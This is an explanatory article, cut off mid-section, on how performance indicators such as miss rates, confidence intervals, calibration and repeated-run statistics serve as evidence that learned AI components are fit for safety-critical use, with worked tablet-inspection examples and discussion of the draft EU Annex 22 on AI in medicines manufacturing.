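# Performance indicators as evidence that probabilistic AI is fit for a safety-critical purpose

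## What it means to validate a component learned from data

A safety-critical system is one whose errors can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and the machines that inspect medicines before they leave the factory. Many such systems now contain learned components. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the software around it. People call this kind of AI probabilistic, mostly because its makers can estimate how often it will be wrong but cannot list in advance the cases it will get wrong. Before a learned component goes into service, someone has to show that it is good enough for the job. Much of the evidence consists of performance indicators, which are numbers that engineers measure on test cases or in operation, such as the share of defective products that an inspection camera lets through.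 Engineers and regulators disagree about how much such numbers can prove.

### Intended use, verification and validation

A tablet factory might use a camera above a conveyor belt to inspect its tablets. Software uses the camera's images to label each tablet "accept" or "reject", and a jet of air blows the rejected tablets off the belt. The software learned the difference from photographs of good and defective tablets.

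Judging such a camera requires knowing its intended use, which is the written description of the task, users, inputs and conditions for which the maker offers it. The camera is fit for purpose if it is good enough and safe enough for that use. A camera fit to inspect white, uncoated tablets under the factory's own lamps may be unfit to inspect sugar-coated tablets, or the same tablets under different lamps.

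PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a set of draft rules that the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) put out for consultation in 2025, covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in medicines manufacturing. The European Medicines Agency then scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert input on developing the annex further, according to a news item, GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Under the draft, a manufacturer should write and approve a description of the model's intended use before acceptance testing begins. The description should cover common and rare variations in the inputs and any known limitations, and a specialist in the manufacturing process should be responsible for its adequacy. If the manufacturer has tested the model less because it only advises a human operator, the description should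 also state the operator's responsibility.

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it serves its users' needs. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, phrases these as the questions "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The formal definitions in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, are more alike than these questions suggest. Both refer to confirmation by examination and objective evidence, but for validation the requirements must be those of "a specific intended use".

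A product can pass verification and fail validation because written requirements only approximate what people want. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light. The rule doesn't account for a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. In the tablet factory, the requirement might be to reject every tablet with a chip wider than one millimetre. A camera could do that flawlessly and still let through tablets with cracked coatings, because nobody thought to write a requirement about coatings.

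### How conventional software is accepted

Civil aviation has one of the most developed systems for accepting software whose behaviour programmers wrote by hand. Analysts start with the aircraft and work out what would happen if each function that the software performs failed. Failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out. The analysts then grade each failure by the severity of its worst credible effect, and the grade determines how rigorously the developers must work.

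DO-178C, published in 2011, sets out this work. In *AC 20-115D*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises the standard as an acceptable route to approval, provided that the developer satisfies all the objectives for the software's level. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of level E. The table shows the number of objectives for each level, from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), alongside the probability limits for aircraft system failures, from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

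| Severity | Effect on people on board | Highest allowed probability per flight hour, roughly | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
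| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

Much of the work behind these objectives is connecting documents to one another. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design, write code from the design, and record which code and tests belong to which requirement. Suppose an older, hand-programmed inspection machine must reject tablets less than 8.0 millimetres across. One line of code compares the measured diameter with 8.0, and three tests feed it 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1. An assessor can trace the requirement to the code and tests, and back again. Tracing backward matters too, because code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. NASA's software handbook recommends this two-way tracing partly to make sure developers build only what the requirements call for.

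Tests become more demanding as severity rises. At level C they must execute every statement in the code. At level B they must also take every branch in each direction, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. But testing is only part of the evidence. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may still suit simple systems, but that complex ones can have too many states to test, or states that nobody can fully determine. Assurance therefore also relies heavily on disciplined development, with reviews and analysis at each stage. The IET reports that engineers outside aviation likewise do not regard testing alone as sufficient for any real-world computer system.

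All of this is indirect evidence. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes traceability as a proxy for the qualities assessors care about, such as safety and reliability. The proxy is persuasive when a person can read a requirement and find the code that implements it, which is seldom possible for a learned component.

### Random and systematic failure

The table contains a failure probability for an aircraft system, but DO-178C contains none for software, because systematic failure differs from random failure.

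A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. Nobody knows which day the lamp above the conveyor belt will burn out, but records from thousands of similar lamps give a usable failure rate. Engineers can combine such rates to calculate how often a whole system will fail. If the result is too high, they can fit a second lamp, since two lamps are unlikely to burn out in the same minute.

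A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and it recurs whenever its trigger does. The FAA calls the mistake an "error" and uses "failure" for what may result from it. If a program mishandles the date 29 February, every copy fails on that day, including any running as a backup, though the program may work perfectly for the four years in between. There is no obvious equivalent here to the service records of lamps. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for such software, states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

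Aviation guidance therefore deliberately omits failure probabilities for software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that hardware must be shown to meet a numerical target, while software is given an assurance level and its developers concentrate on finding and correcting mistakes. The same severity grade determines both the target and the level, but developing software to level A does not imply that it fails less than once in a billion hours, or at any other particular rate.

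The hardware numbers come from fairly rough estimates. As the FAA recounts, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA still limits the use of these figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and a design in which one broken part could bring down the aircraft is unacceptable even if it meets the number.

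Learned components are software, but Pai expects aviation regulators to require a numerical safety target for them in addition to an assurance level. If they do, a measured error rate will have to serve as evidence that a piece of software meets a numerical target, which aviation has so far required only of hardware.

### Training, test data and generalisation

The core of a learned component is a model, a mathematical rule that turns an input into an output. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, here photographs marked "good" or "defective". The algorithm gradually changes the parameters so that the model's answers match the labels more often. A model is static if its parameters are frozen before use. The tablet camera contains a static model,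 the only kind that the draft PIC/S annex covers.

Doing well on the training photographs proves little, since a model could in effect memorise them. The factory needs a model that generalises, which means that it gives correct answers on tablets it has never seen. In Pai's formulation, there is a true but usually unknown function that gives the right answer for every possible input, and a model that generalises perfectly agrees with it everywhere. Real models fall short of this. Some overfit, which means that they learn details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Others rely on the wrong feature. The IET repeats what it calls an anecdote about a program that was meant to recognise fish but sorted the pictures by the fingers holding the fish.

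Engineers estimate how well a model generalises by running it on test data, which are examples kept apart from everything that shaped the model. Machine-learning practitioners usually split their data three ways, and they use "validation data" to mean the portion used during development to compare versions of a model and tune its settings. The glossary of the PIC/S draft uses the term in the same way, while the IET calls this portion "verification data". Neither term refers to validation in the safety engineer's sense. Developers choose the version that scores best on the tuning data, so that score tends to overstate how well the model generalises. Evidence of fitness for purpose has to come from test data that played no part in the choice.

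### Measuring the tablet camera

Suppose the factory tests its camera on 10,000 tablets that it has not used before. Laboratory inspection has established that 100 are defective and 9,900 are good. The camera rejects 95 of the defective tablets and accepts the other 5. It also rejects 198 good tablets and accepts the remaining 9,702. These four counts form a confusion matrix, and the usual indicators are all ratios calculated from them.

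| Indicator | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of defective tablets that the camera rejects | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Miss rate | Share of defective tablets that it accepts | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| False-reject rate | Share of good tablets that it rejects | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |
| Precision | Share of rejected tablets that are really defective | 95 / 293 | 32.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all tablets that it labels correctly | 9,797 / 10,000 | 97.97% |

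The same camera thus scores between 32% and 98%, depending on the indicator. Precision is low because good tablets outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% false-reject rate produces twice as many wrong rejections as right ones. Accuracy is high, but a camera that accepted every tablet would score 99%. The miss rate is more relevant to the patient, who might swallow a defective tablet.

But 5% is only what happened in this test. Another 100 defective tablets from the same production might have brought three misses, or nine. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Let p be the true miss rate, the share that the camera would miss over an unlimited supply of such tablets. If each defective tablet is a separate random draw from that supply, the probability of exactly k misses among 100 is

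C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k tablets out of 100. One standard method then tries out different values of p. If p were 11.3%, a result as good as five misses or fewer would turn up in only 2.5% of tests. If p were 1.6%, a result as bad as five misses or more would be equally rare. Values outside these two limits fit the result worse still, and so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

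The 95% describes the method, and any single interval either contains the true miss rate or does not. If the factory repeated the whole test many times with fresh tablets and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This test's result is compatible with a camera that misses one defective tablet in nine, more than twice the measured rate.

The interval for the miss rate is wide because only the 100 defective tablets, out of the 10,000 tested, count towards it. The false-reject rate is measured on the 9,900 good tablets, so its interval is much narrower, from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Splitting the defective tablets by type leaves even fewer for each miss rate. If 20 had hairline cracks and all five misses were among them, the measured miss rate for cracks would be 25%, with an interval from about 9% to 49%. To address this, the draft PIC/S annex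 calls for enough test data, overall and in every subgroup, to calculate the indicators with "adequate statistical confidence", but it does not give a numerical threshold.

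## Where the probability comes from: random inputs, varying outputs and confidence scores

The confidence interval for the camera's miss rate treated every defective tablet as a random draw. The randomness comes from the tablets, because nobody knows which ones will come down the belt next. The camera's model has frozen parameters, so it always gives the same label to the same stored photograph. Other learned components, such as the language models behind chatbots, can answer the same question differently on different runs. Many components, whether or not their answers vary, also attach a score such as 0.97 to each answer. Engineers call all three properties "probabilistic", although a component can have one without the others and each requires a different kind of test.

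### Random inputs to a fixed model

Because a static model's mistakes are systematic, Pai derives their probability from the inputs. Let Pr(x) be the share of all inputs, over a long period of use, that are exactly x. Let w(x) be 1 if the model gives the wrong output for x, and 0 if it gives the right one. Then

failure probability = Σ Pr(x) × w(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input. In words, it is the combined share of the inputs that the model gets wrong.

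Suppose a camera makes only two kinds of mistake. It accepts tablets with a hairline crack parallel to the lamplight, which make up 2 in every 10,000 on the belt. It also rejects good tablets with a bright reflection near the edge, which make up 50 in every 10,000. Its failure probability is 0.0002 + 0.0050 = 0.0052, or about one wrong label in 190. If a glossier coating makes the reflections four times as common, the failure probability rises to 0.0202, even though the model is unchanged. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its input distribution. It also gives a wasted good tablet the same weight as a cracked one that reaches a patient. An engineer who wants the miss rate has to restrict the sum to defective tablets and rescale their shares so that they add up to one.

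Nobody can calculate the sum directly for a real camera, because nobody has a list of all possible photographs with their frequencies and correct labels. The proportion of wrong answers on test data estimates the sum if the test data contain each kind of input about as often as it occurs in use.

Pai uses the failure probability to include a learned component's mistakes in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how likely combinations of failures are to cause an accident. Pai acknowledges that aviation doesn't usually treat software this way, but argues that the randomness of the inputs justifies it. This justification is weaker when similar inputs arrive together. If a worn press cracks every tablet in the same way for an hour, the camera may accept one cracked tablet after another, even if it performs well on average over the long run.

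### Sampling in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then usually samples, which means it picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose a factory uses a language model to judge whether a production fault poses a high or a medium risk, and the model gives "high" a probability of 0.6 and "medium" 0.4. Over many runs on the same fault report, the answer will be "medium" about four times in ten.

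A setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, it squares probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which become 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At T = 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Varying output requires only a small change to Pai's formula. In place of w(x), which is either 0 or 1, put q(x), the probability that a single run gets input x wrong:

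failure probability = Σ Pr(x) × q(x)

If "high" is the right answer for the fault report, then q is 0.4 at a temperature of 1 and 0 under greedy decoding. When a component's output is deterministic, every q is 0 or 1.

### Variation with sampling switched off

Greedy decoding can give different texts for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports 1,000 runs of a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

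The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two texts can differ as well.

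Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary use of language models. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The lab says the variation comes from batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The server may divide the additions differently for a batch of five than for a batch of fifty, so each user's result depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) supports this account and adds that the hardware need not use a random number generator.

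The practical difference is that engineers can control batching. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model.

Changing the hardware brings variation back. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small language models on three types of GPU at temperature zero, using four sets of mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model and question set, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. Even on a single GPU, up to 25% of comparisons between runs showed a difference. The team then fixed the order of addition in the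 layers that do most of the computation. Every problem then gave identical text on all three GPU types in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, one problem differed by a single token, which did not affect the final answer.

Higher precision reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Cooper and colleagues found that the most probable token was less than about 10% more probable than the second at about 1% of the positions they examined. Rounding error can reverse the order of two tokens this close. They found that the number of reversals falls in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision leaves about a tenth as many.

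Outputs can differ in wording but give the same answer, so Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy. They ran four models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For the worst-affected model, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That set contains only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. At higher numerical precision, the variation fell to zero on the small set and about 0.1 points on the large one.

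These percentages come from mathematics, science and programming questions, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for a diagnosis or a decision to release medicines. But the same mechanism should apply. Long answers are more likely to vary, because each additional token is another chance for the model to pick a different token that was almost as likely. A model that outputs only "accept" or "reject" has few such chances, and its answer will vary only for inputs close to the boundary between the two.

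Outputs can also vary because the model or its inputs have changed unnoticed, rather than because of arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes making language models deterministic, notes that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. In runs that spanned midnight, this alone made up to 37.6% of results differ between GPU types. A tester who repeats a question ten times in an afternoon would detect neither problem.

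### Confidence scores and calibration

Many models attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output, and users tend to read it as the chance that the output is right. That reading is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that for every score s, a share s of the outputs with that score are right. For example, 90% of the outputs that score 0.90 should be right.

In the test of 10,000 tablets, the camera labelled 9,797 correctly. Suppose that it also gave each label one of three scores.

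| Score | Labels | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,500 | 9,405 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The camera is well calibrated at 0.99 and close at 0.70, but overconfident at 0.90. A score of 0.90 implies 40 wrong labels among the 400, but there were 80. Engineers often summarise such a table by the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the share of labels that were right, weighted by the number of labels at each score. Here it is 0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.4 percentage points. This looks excellent because the many easy tablets outweigh the few doubtful ones in the average.

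A well-calibrated model can still be useless. In a factory where 99% of tablets are good, a camera that labelled every tablet "accept" with a score of 0.99 would be perfectly calibrated but would never catch a defect. Calibration also depends on the input distribution. If the share of defective tablets rose to 5%, the same scores would be too high.

A confidence score does not measure how much a model's output varies between runs. A static model that labels a photograph "accept" with a score of 0.90 will give the same label and score every time, so the label is either always right or always wrong. The 0.90 refers to the whole group of photographs that receive this score. A language model's probabilities are less directly related to correctness, because they concern which token comes next, and a false statement can be a very probable continuation. These probabilities also vary between runs.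 *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured them in four models while other requests shared the processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, so a score taken from such a model is least stable when the model is least certain.

Under the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S, manufacturers should log confidence scores during testing, where applicable, and consider an "undecided" output when the score is very low. The draft does not mention calibration. Uncalibrated scores may be enough to pick out doubtful cases, because a threshold works as long as errors are more common at lower scores. However, a score used in a risk calculation needs to be calibrated.

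### Two systems that are right 99% of the time

A team tests two systems on the same 1,000 cases, and each gets 990 right. The fixed system always fails the same ten cases, while the varying system has a 1% chance of error on every case, independently on each run. The team cannot distinguish the systems from their scores on this run, but it can by running the test again. The fixed system will fail the same ten cases, and the varying system will fail about ten, nearly all of them new. The expected number of cases that the varying system fails in both runs is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1.

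Now let the team run each system three times per case and take the majority answer. The varying system gives a wrong majority only if at least two of the three runs are wrong. With an error probability p for each run, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which for p = 0.01 comes to 0.000298, or about 0.03%. Voting has made the system more than thirty times as reliable. The fixed system still fails its ten cases, three votes to none, and its error rate remains 1%.

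Voting works this well only if the runs err independently and each run is more likely right than wrong. If each run has a 60% chance of error, a vote of three has a 65% chance of error. Most real systems lie between the two extremes. They always get some cases right, always get others wrong, and give answers that vary from run to run on the rest. Repetition helps with the varying cases that they usually get right.

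The two systems also respond differently when the mix of inputs changes. The varying system will be wrong 1% of the time for any mix of these cases, because its q is 0.01 for all of them. The fixed system's failure probability is the combined share of its ten bad cases, which could fall to zero if those cases never occur in use, or rise far above 1% if a new supplier or hospital makes them common.

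An example from medicines manufacturing shows how such errors can cluster. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that proposed risk grades for reports of production faults. Developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The reports there lacked words the tool had learned to look for, such as "sterile", so it graded every fault medium or low, including some that deserved a high grade. Staff approved the grades because each one looked plausible, and the pattern emerged only when reviewers compared several months of results by site. Running the tool three times on the same report would probably have produced the same low grade each time.

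Once somebody has found such a cluster, however, engineers can use its regularity to reproduce the failure, look for its cause, retrain the model and check the same cases again. This is an advantage over the varying system, which has no particular cases to study.

### More runs or more cases

A test of a varying system needs two numbers: n, the number of cases, and k, the number of runs on each. The uncertainty in the measured error rate comes from two sources. The cases in the test might be harder or easier than usual, and the runs on those cases might have gone better or worse than usual. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the corresponding quantities data variance and prediction variance, and shows that they add up to the total. With q(x) as the error probability on case x, the variance between cases, B, is the variance of q(x) from one case to another. The variance within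 cases, W, is the average of q(x) × (1 − q(x)). If the cases are independent draws from the intended use and the runs are independent as well, the standard error of the measured error rate is

standard error = √( (B + W/k) / n )

The measured rate will usually fall within about two standard errors of the true one. Adding cases reduces the whole standard error, but adding runs reduces only the contribution from W, because k divides only W.

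For the varying system, all cases have the same q, so B is zero and W is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. For the fixed system, nothing changes between runs, so W is zero and B is 0.0099. The table gives the standard error of each system's error rate in percentage points.

| Test | Varying system | Fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 1 run each | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 cases, 10 runs each | 0.10 | 0.31 |
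| 10,000 cases, 1 run each | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both of the larger tests produce 10,000 answers. For the fixed system, nine tenths of the answers in the repeated test are copies that add no information. An analyst who treated all 10,000 as independent would report a standard error of 0.10 instead of the correct 0.31. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against this kind of pooling.

The same work gives an example between the extremes, in which the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with a single run per case, two runs cut the variance of the result by a third, four runs by half and six by five ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, so unlimited runs on 100 such cases give the same precision as one run on each of 300.

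Repetition is still worthwhile when cases are scarce, as they often are for rare diseases or defects. It also shows how failures are spread across cases, which the average error rate does not. Over ten runs, the varying system will fail at least once on about 96 of the 1,000 cases, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is 9.6%, while the fixed system fails on ten. In service each patient or tablet normally gets one run, so the average error rate is the right measure of overall risk. But a doctor who runs the varying system ten times on each scan should expect conflicting answers for roughly one scan in ten.

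The runs must also reflect the variation that will occur in service. Ten runs on one idle machine may agree, but the outputs could still differ on a busy server with a different GPU. Yuan and colleagues recommend using random sampling with several runs and reporting the average with error bars. If only one greedy run is feasible, they recommend higher numerical precision.

### The exclusion in the draft Annex 22

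European regulators' draft Annex 22 covers critical applications of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that makers of medicines must follow, and applies to models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models that might not do so, which it describes as having a "probabilistic output", "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The regulators therefore also exclude generative AI and large language models from these applications. Manufacturers may use them in other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs.

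The draft therefore rejects just one kind of probabilistic model. It allows the tablet camera, even though the camera has a failure probability and may report confidence scores. Summaries of the draft tend to leave out this distinction. For example, IFPMA (2026), the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers, describes the draft as excluding "dynamic, probabilistic, and generative AI" without explaining which sense of "probabilistic" it means.

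The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but its other clauses suggest some. Manufacturers must write a test script in advance and keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. With deterministic output, an inspector can rerun the script a year later and should get the same result for every tablet. Any difference would show that somebody had changed the model or the system around it. With varying output, a difference could also be due to chance, and it takes a statistical comparison to tell which. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch accepts that varying output cannot be tested against fully predefined expected results. Cooper and colleagues likewise argue that auditing in finance, healthcare and law requires replaying a model's exact response.

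Errors are also easier to trace. The draft requires manufacturers to record which features of the test data contributed to a model's decision and to review whether they were relevant. If the camera accepts a cracked tablet, an engineer can load the photograph, reproduce the mistake and see which part of the image influenced it. But if a language model gives a wrong answer because of an unlucky random draw, a second run may give the right answer for different reasons. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by storing the random numbers and exact configuration used in each run.

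The exclusion does not guarantee a low error rate. Of the two systems above, it would admit the one that always fails the same ten cases and bar the one whose error rate could be cut to 0.03% by a majority vote of three runs. A deterministic model can also be unstable when its input changes slightly. Identical inputs are rare in practice, because two photographs of the same tablet differ slightly in position and light, and the model may accept one and reject the other. A language model at temperature zero might return identical text for identical prompts and still change its answer when somebody adds a comma.

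The boundary is also less sharp than the wording suggests. The routines that Thinking Machines Lab and Cooper and colleagues have built can make a language model's output repeatable, though the model runs more slowly. Such a model would meet the draft's definition of deterministic output, so it would be excluded only because it is a language model. Conversely, image classifiers use the same rounded arithmetic. If a factory processed photographs in groups of varying size, the last digits of a score might change from run to run, and very occasionally the label might change too. Taken literally, "identical outputs" could therefore unintentionally exclude a camera. The drafters could avoid this by specifying whether the score or the label has to be identical, and on what hardware.

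Bogdan Klimas gives a different argument against the exclusion in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a blog post for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). Klimas argues that trained staff do not always reach the same result from the same input. Human inspectors miss defects, and their performance varies from person to person and from day to day. Manufacturers accept this and qualify inspectors by measuring how they perform on known samples. Klimas would treat AI models similarly, with a carefully chosen set of difficult cases, regular requalification and monitoring in between, while keeping conventional validation for the software around the model. Köllisch also notes that manufacturers already validate visual inspection with statistical methods.

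Although the comparison shows that the industry can manage variation, it has limits. Inspectors who work separately tend to make somewhat different mistakes, while a factory may run copies of one model on every line. Klimas concedes that unpredicted behaviour in AI can be "more abrupt, more systemic, and harder to anticipate" than in people, and that some uses might stay off limits, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch of medicine. Yet the worry about systemic failure applies at least as strongly to the static, deterministic models that the draft permits. Every copy of such a model will make the same mistake on the same input, while a model whose output varies may get some of those cases right.

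### The European Medicines Agency's reconsideration

The public consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final document by the end of 2026. In its response, *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, ISPE asks the drafters to make clear that quality risk management, the practice of matching controls to the size of a risk, applies to AI.

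EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announced the summer 2026 workshop, reported that the responses suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency therefore sought expert advice on a "risk-based approach" with guardrails, which are controls that block or flag unsafe outputs. The experts were to present in open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review their contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models as the first topic, with a speaker from EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation.

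EMA's questions to the experts show how far it was prepared to reopen the matter. It asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what evidence, such as validation data, stress tests or failure analyses, would justify relying on guardrails. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The answer could allow EMA to replace a ban on a type of model with a ban on certain uses, which is close to what Klimas proposes.

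EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report but gave no date. On 4 November 2026, Bhandari wrote that the annex was still a consultation draft and that its wording might change.

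## Why measured performance becomes the main evidence

Both sides of the argument about Annex 22 expect a manufacturer to run its model on test cases and count the errors. With conventional software such counts play a smaller part, because assessors can also compare the code with its requirements. The case for giving them the leading part with learned components proceeds by elimination:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, so examples stand in for one.
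2. Engineers cannot trace requirements to a network's individual weights, and tests that exercise all of its code or neurons reveal little about its behaviour.
3. Mathematical proofs about networks cover narrow properties, such as stability under small changes to an input.
4. Explanations such as heat maps show what influenced an output, but not whether it was right.
5. What remains is to sample the component's behaviour on test cases.

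Such an argument fails if one of the rejected alternatives works better than it allows, and each of them works to some extent.

### Examples in place of a specification

A specification gives the right output for a whole class of inputs, including ones nobody has seen yet. For example, the rule that a machine must reject tablets less than 8.0 millimetres across covers every tablet the factory will ever press. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can write complete safety requirements for each software component. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A driver understands "a person on foot", but nobody knows how to define a person in terms of the millions of brightness values a camera delivers.

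Developers collect photographs, ask people to mark the pedestrians and train a model on the result instead of writing a detailed specification. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists this practice among the specific difficulties of assuring such systems. The photographs do not define what the model should do with any other photograph, so *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects a training set as a substitute for a specification. Training does not count as verification either, because the training process makes the model fit its examples.

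Engineers can still write partial specifications. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which a program could use to discard some false detections. *The missing link* (2021) cites a study that took the requirement that a car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing and derived from it that the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. *RBT4DNN* (2025), on requirements-based testing of neural networks, cites *If a human can see it, so should your system*, which bases its standard on human ability.

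These requirements are useful, but examples are still needed. The height rule cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the model has missed. The 50-centimetre rule is precise, but an engineer can check it only on recordings for which the pedestrians' true positions have been established. A standard based on human ability also requires trials with people and pictures. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* itself accepts that rules can only partly define such categories, and proposes relaxing the requirement for a complete specification where software must perceive its surroundings.

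Precise requirements are hard to write mostly for perception tasks. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that the desired properties of a learned controller usually have a precise mathematical form. For example, an engineer can specify that a pump must keep the pressure below a limit, even if a neural network operates the pump.

### Tracing and coverage

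In the hand-programmed inspection machine, an assessor could point to the line of code that contains the number 8.0, but a neural network has no such line. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by weights (the network's parameters), adds up the results and, in the most common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most weights take part in processing most photographs, and no particular weight is responsible for detecting chipped tablets, so an assessor cannot connect the requirement to a specific part of the network.

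Code coverage is poor evidence here for a related reason. The program that runs the network consists largely of a few loops that multiply and add, so testing it with a photograph of one tablet gives almost full statement coverage. Coverage would be just as high if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, even though the camera would no longer work.

Researchers have tried to measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested by the share of its neurons that at least one test activates. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to raise this share, and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural images. One likely reason is that a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of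 active and inactive neurons, even though a handful of tests may be enough to activate each neuron once.

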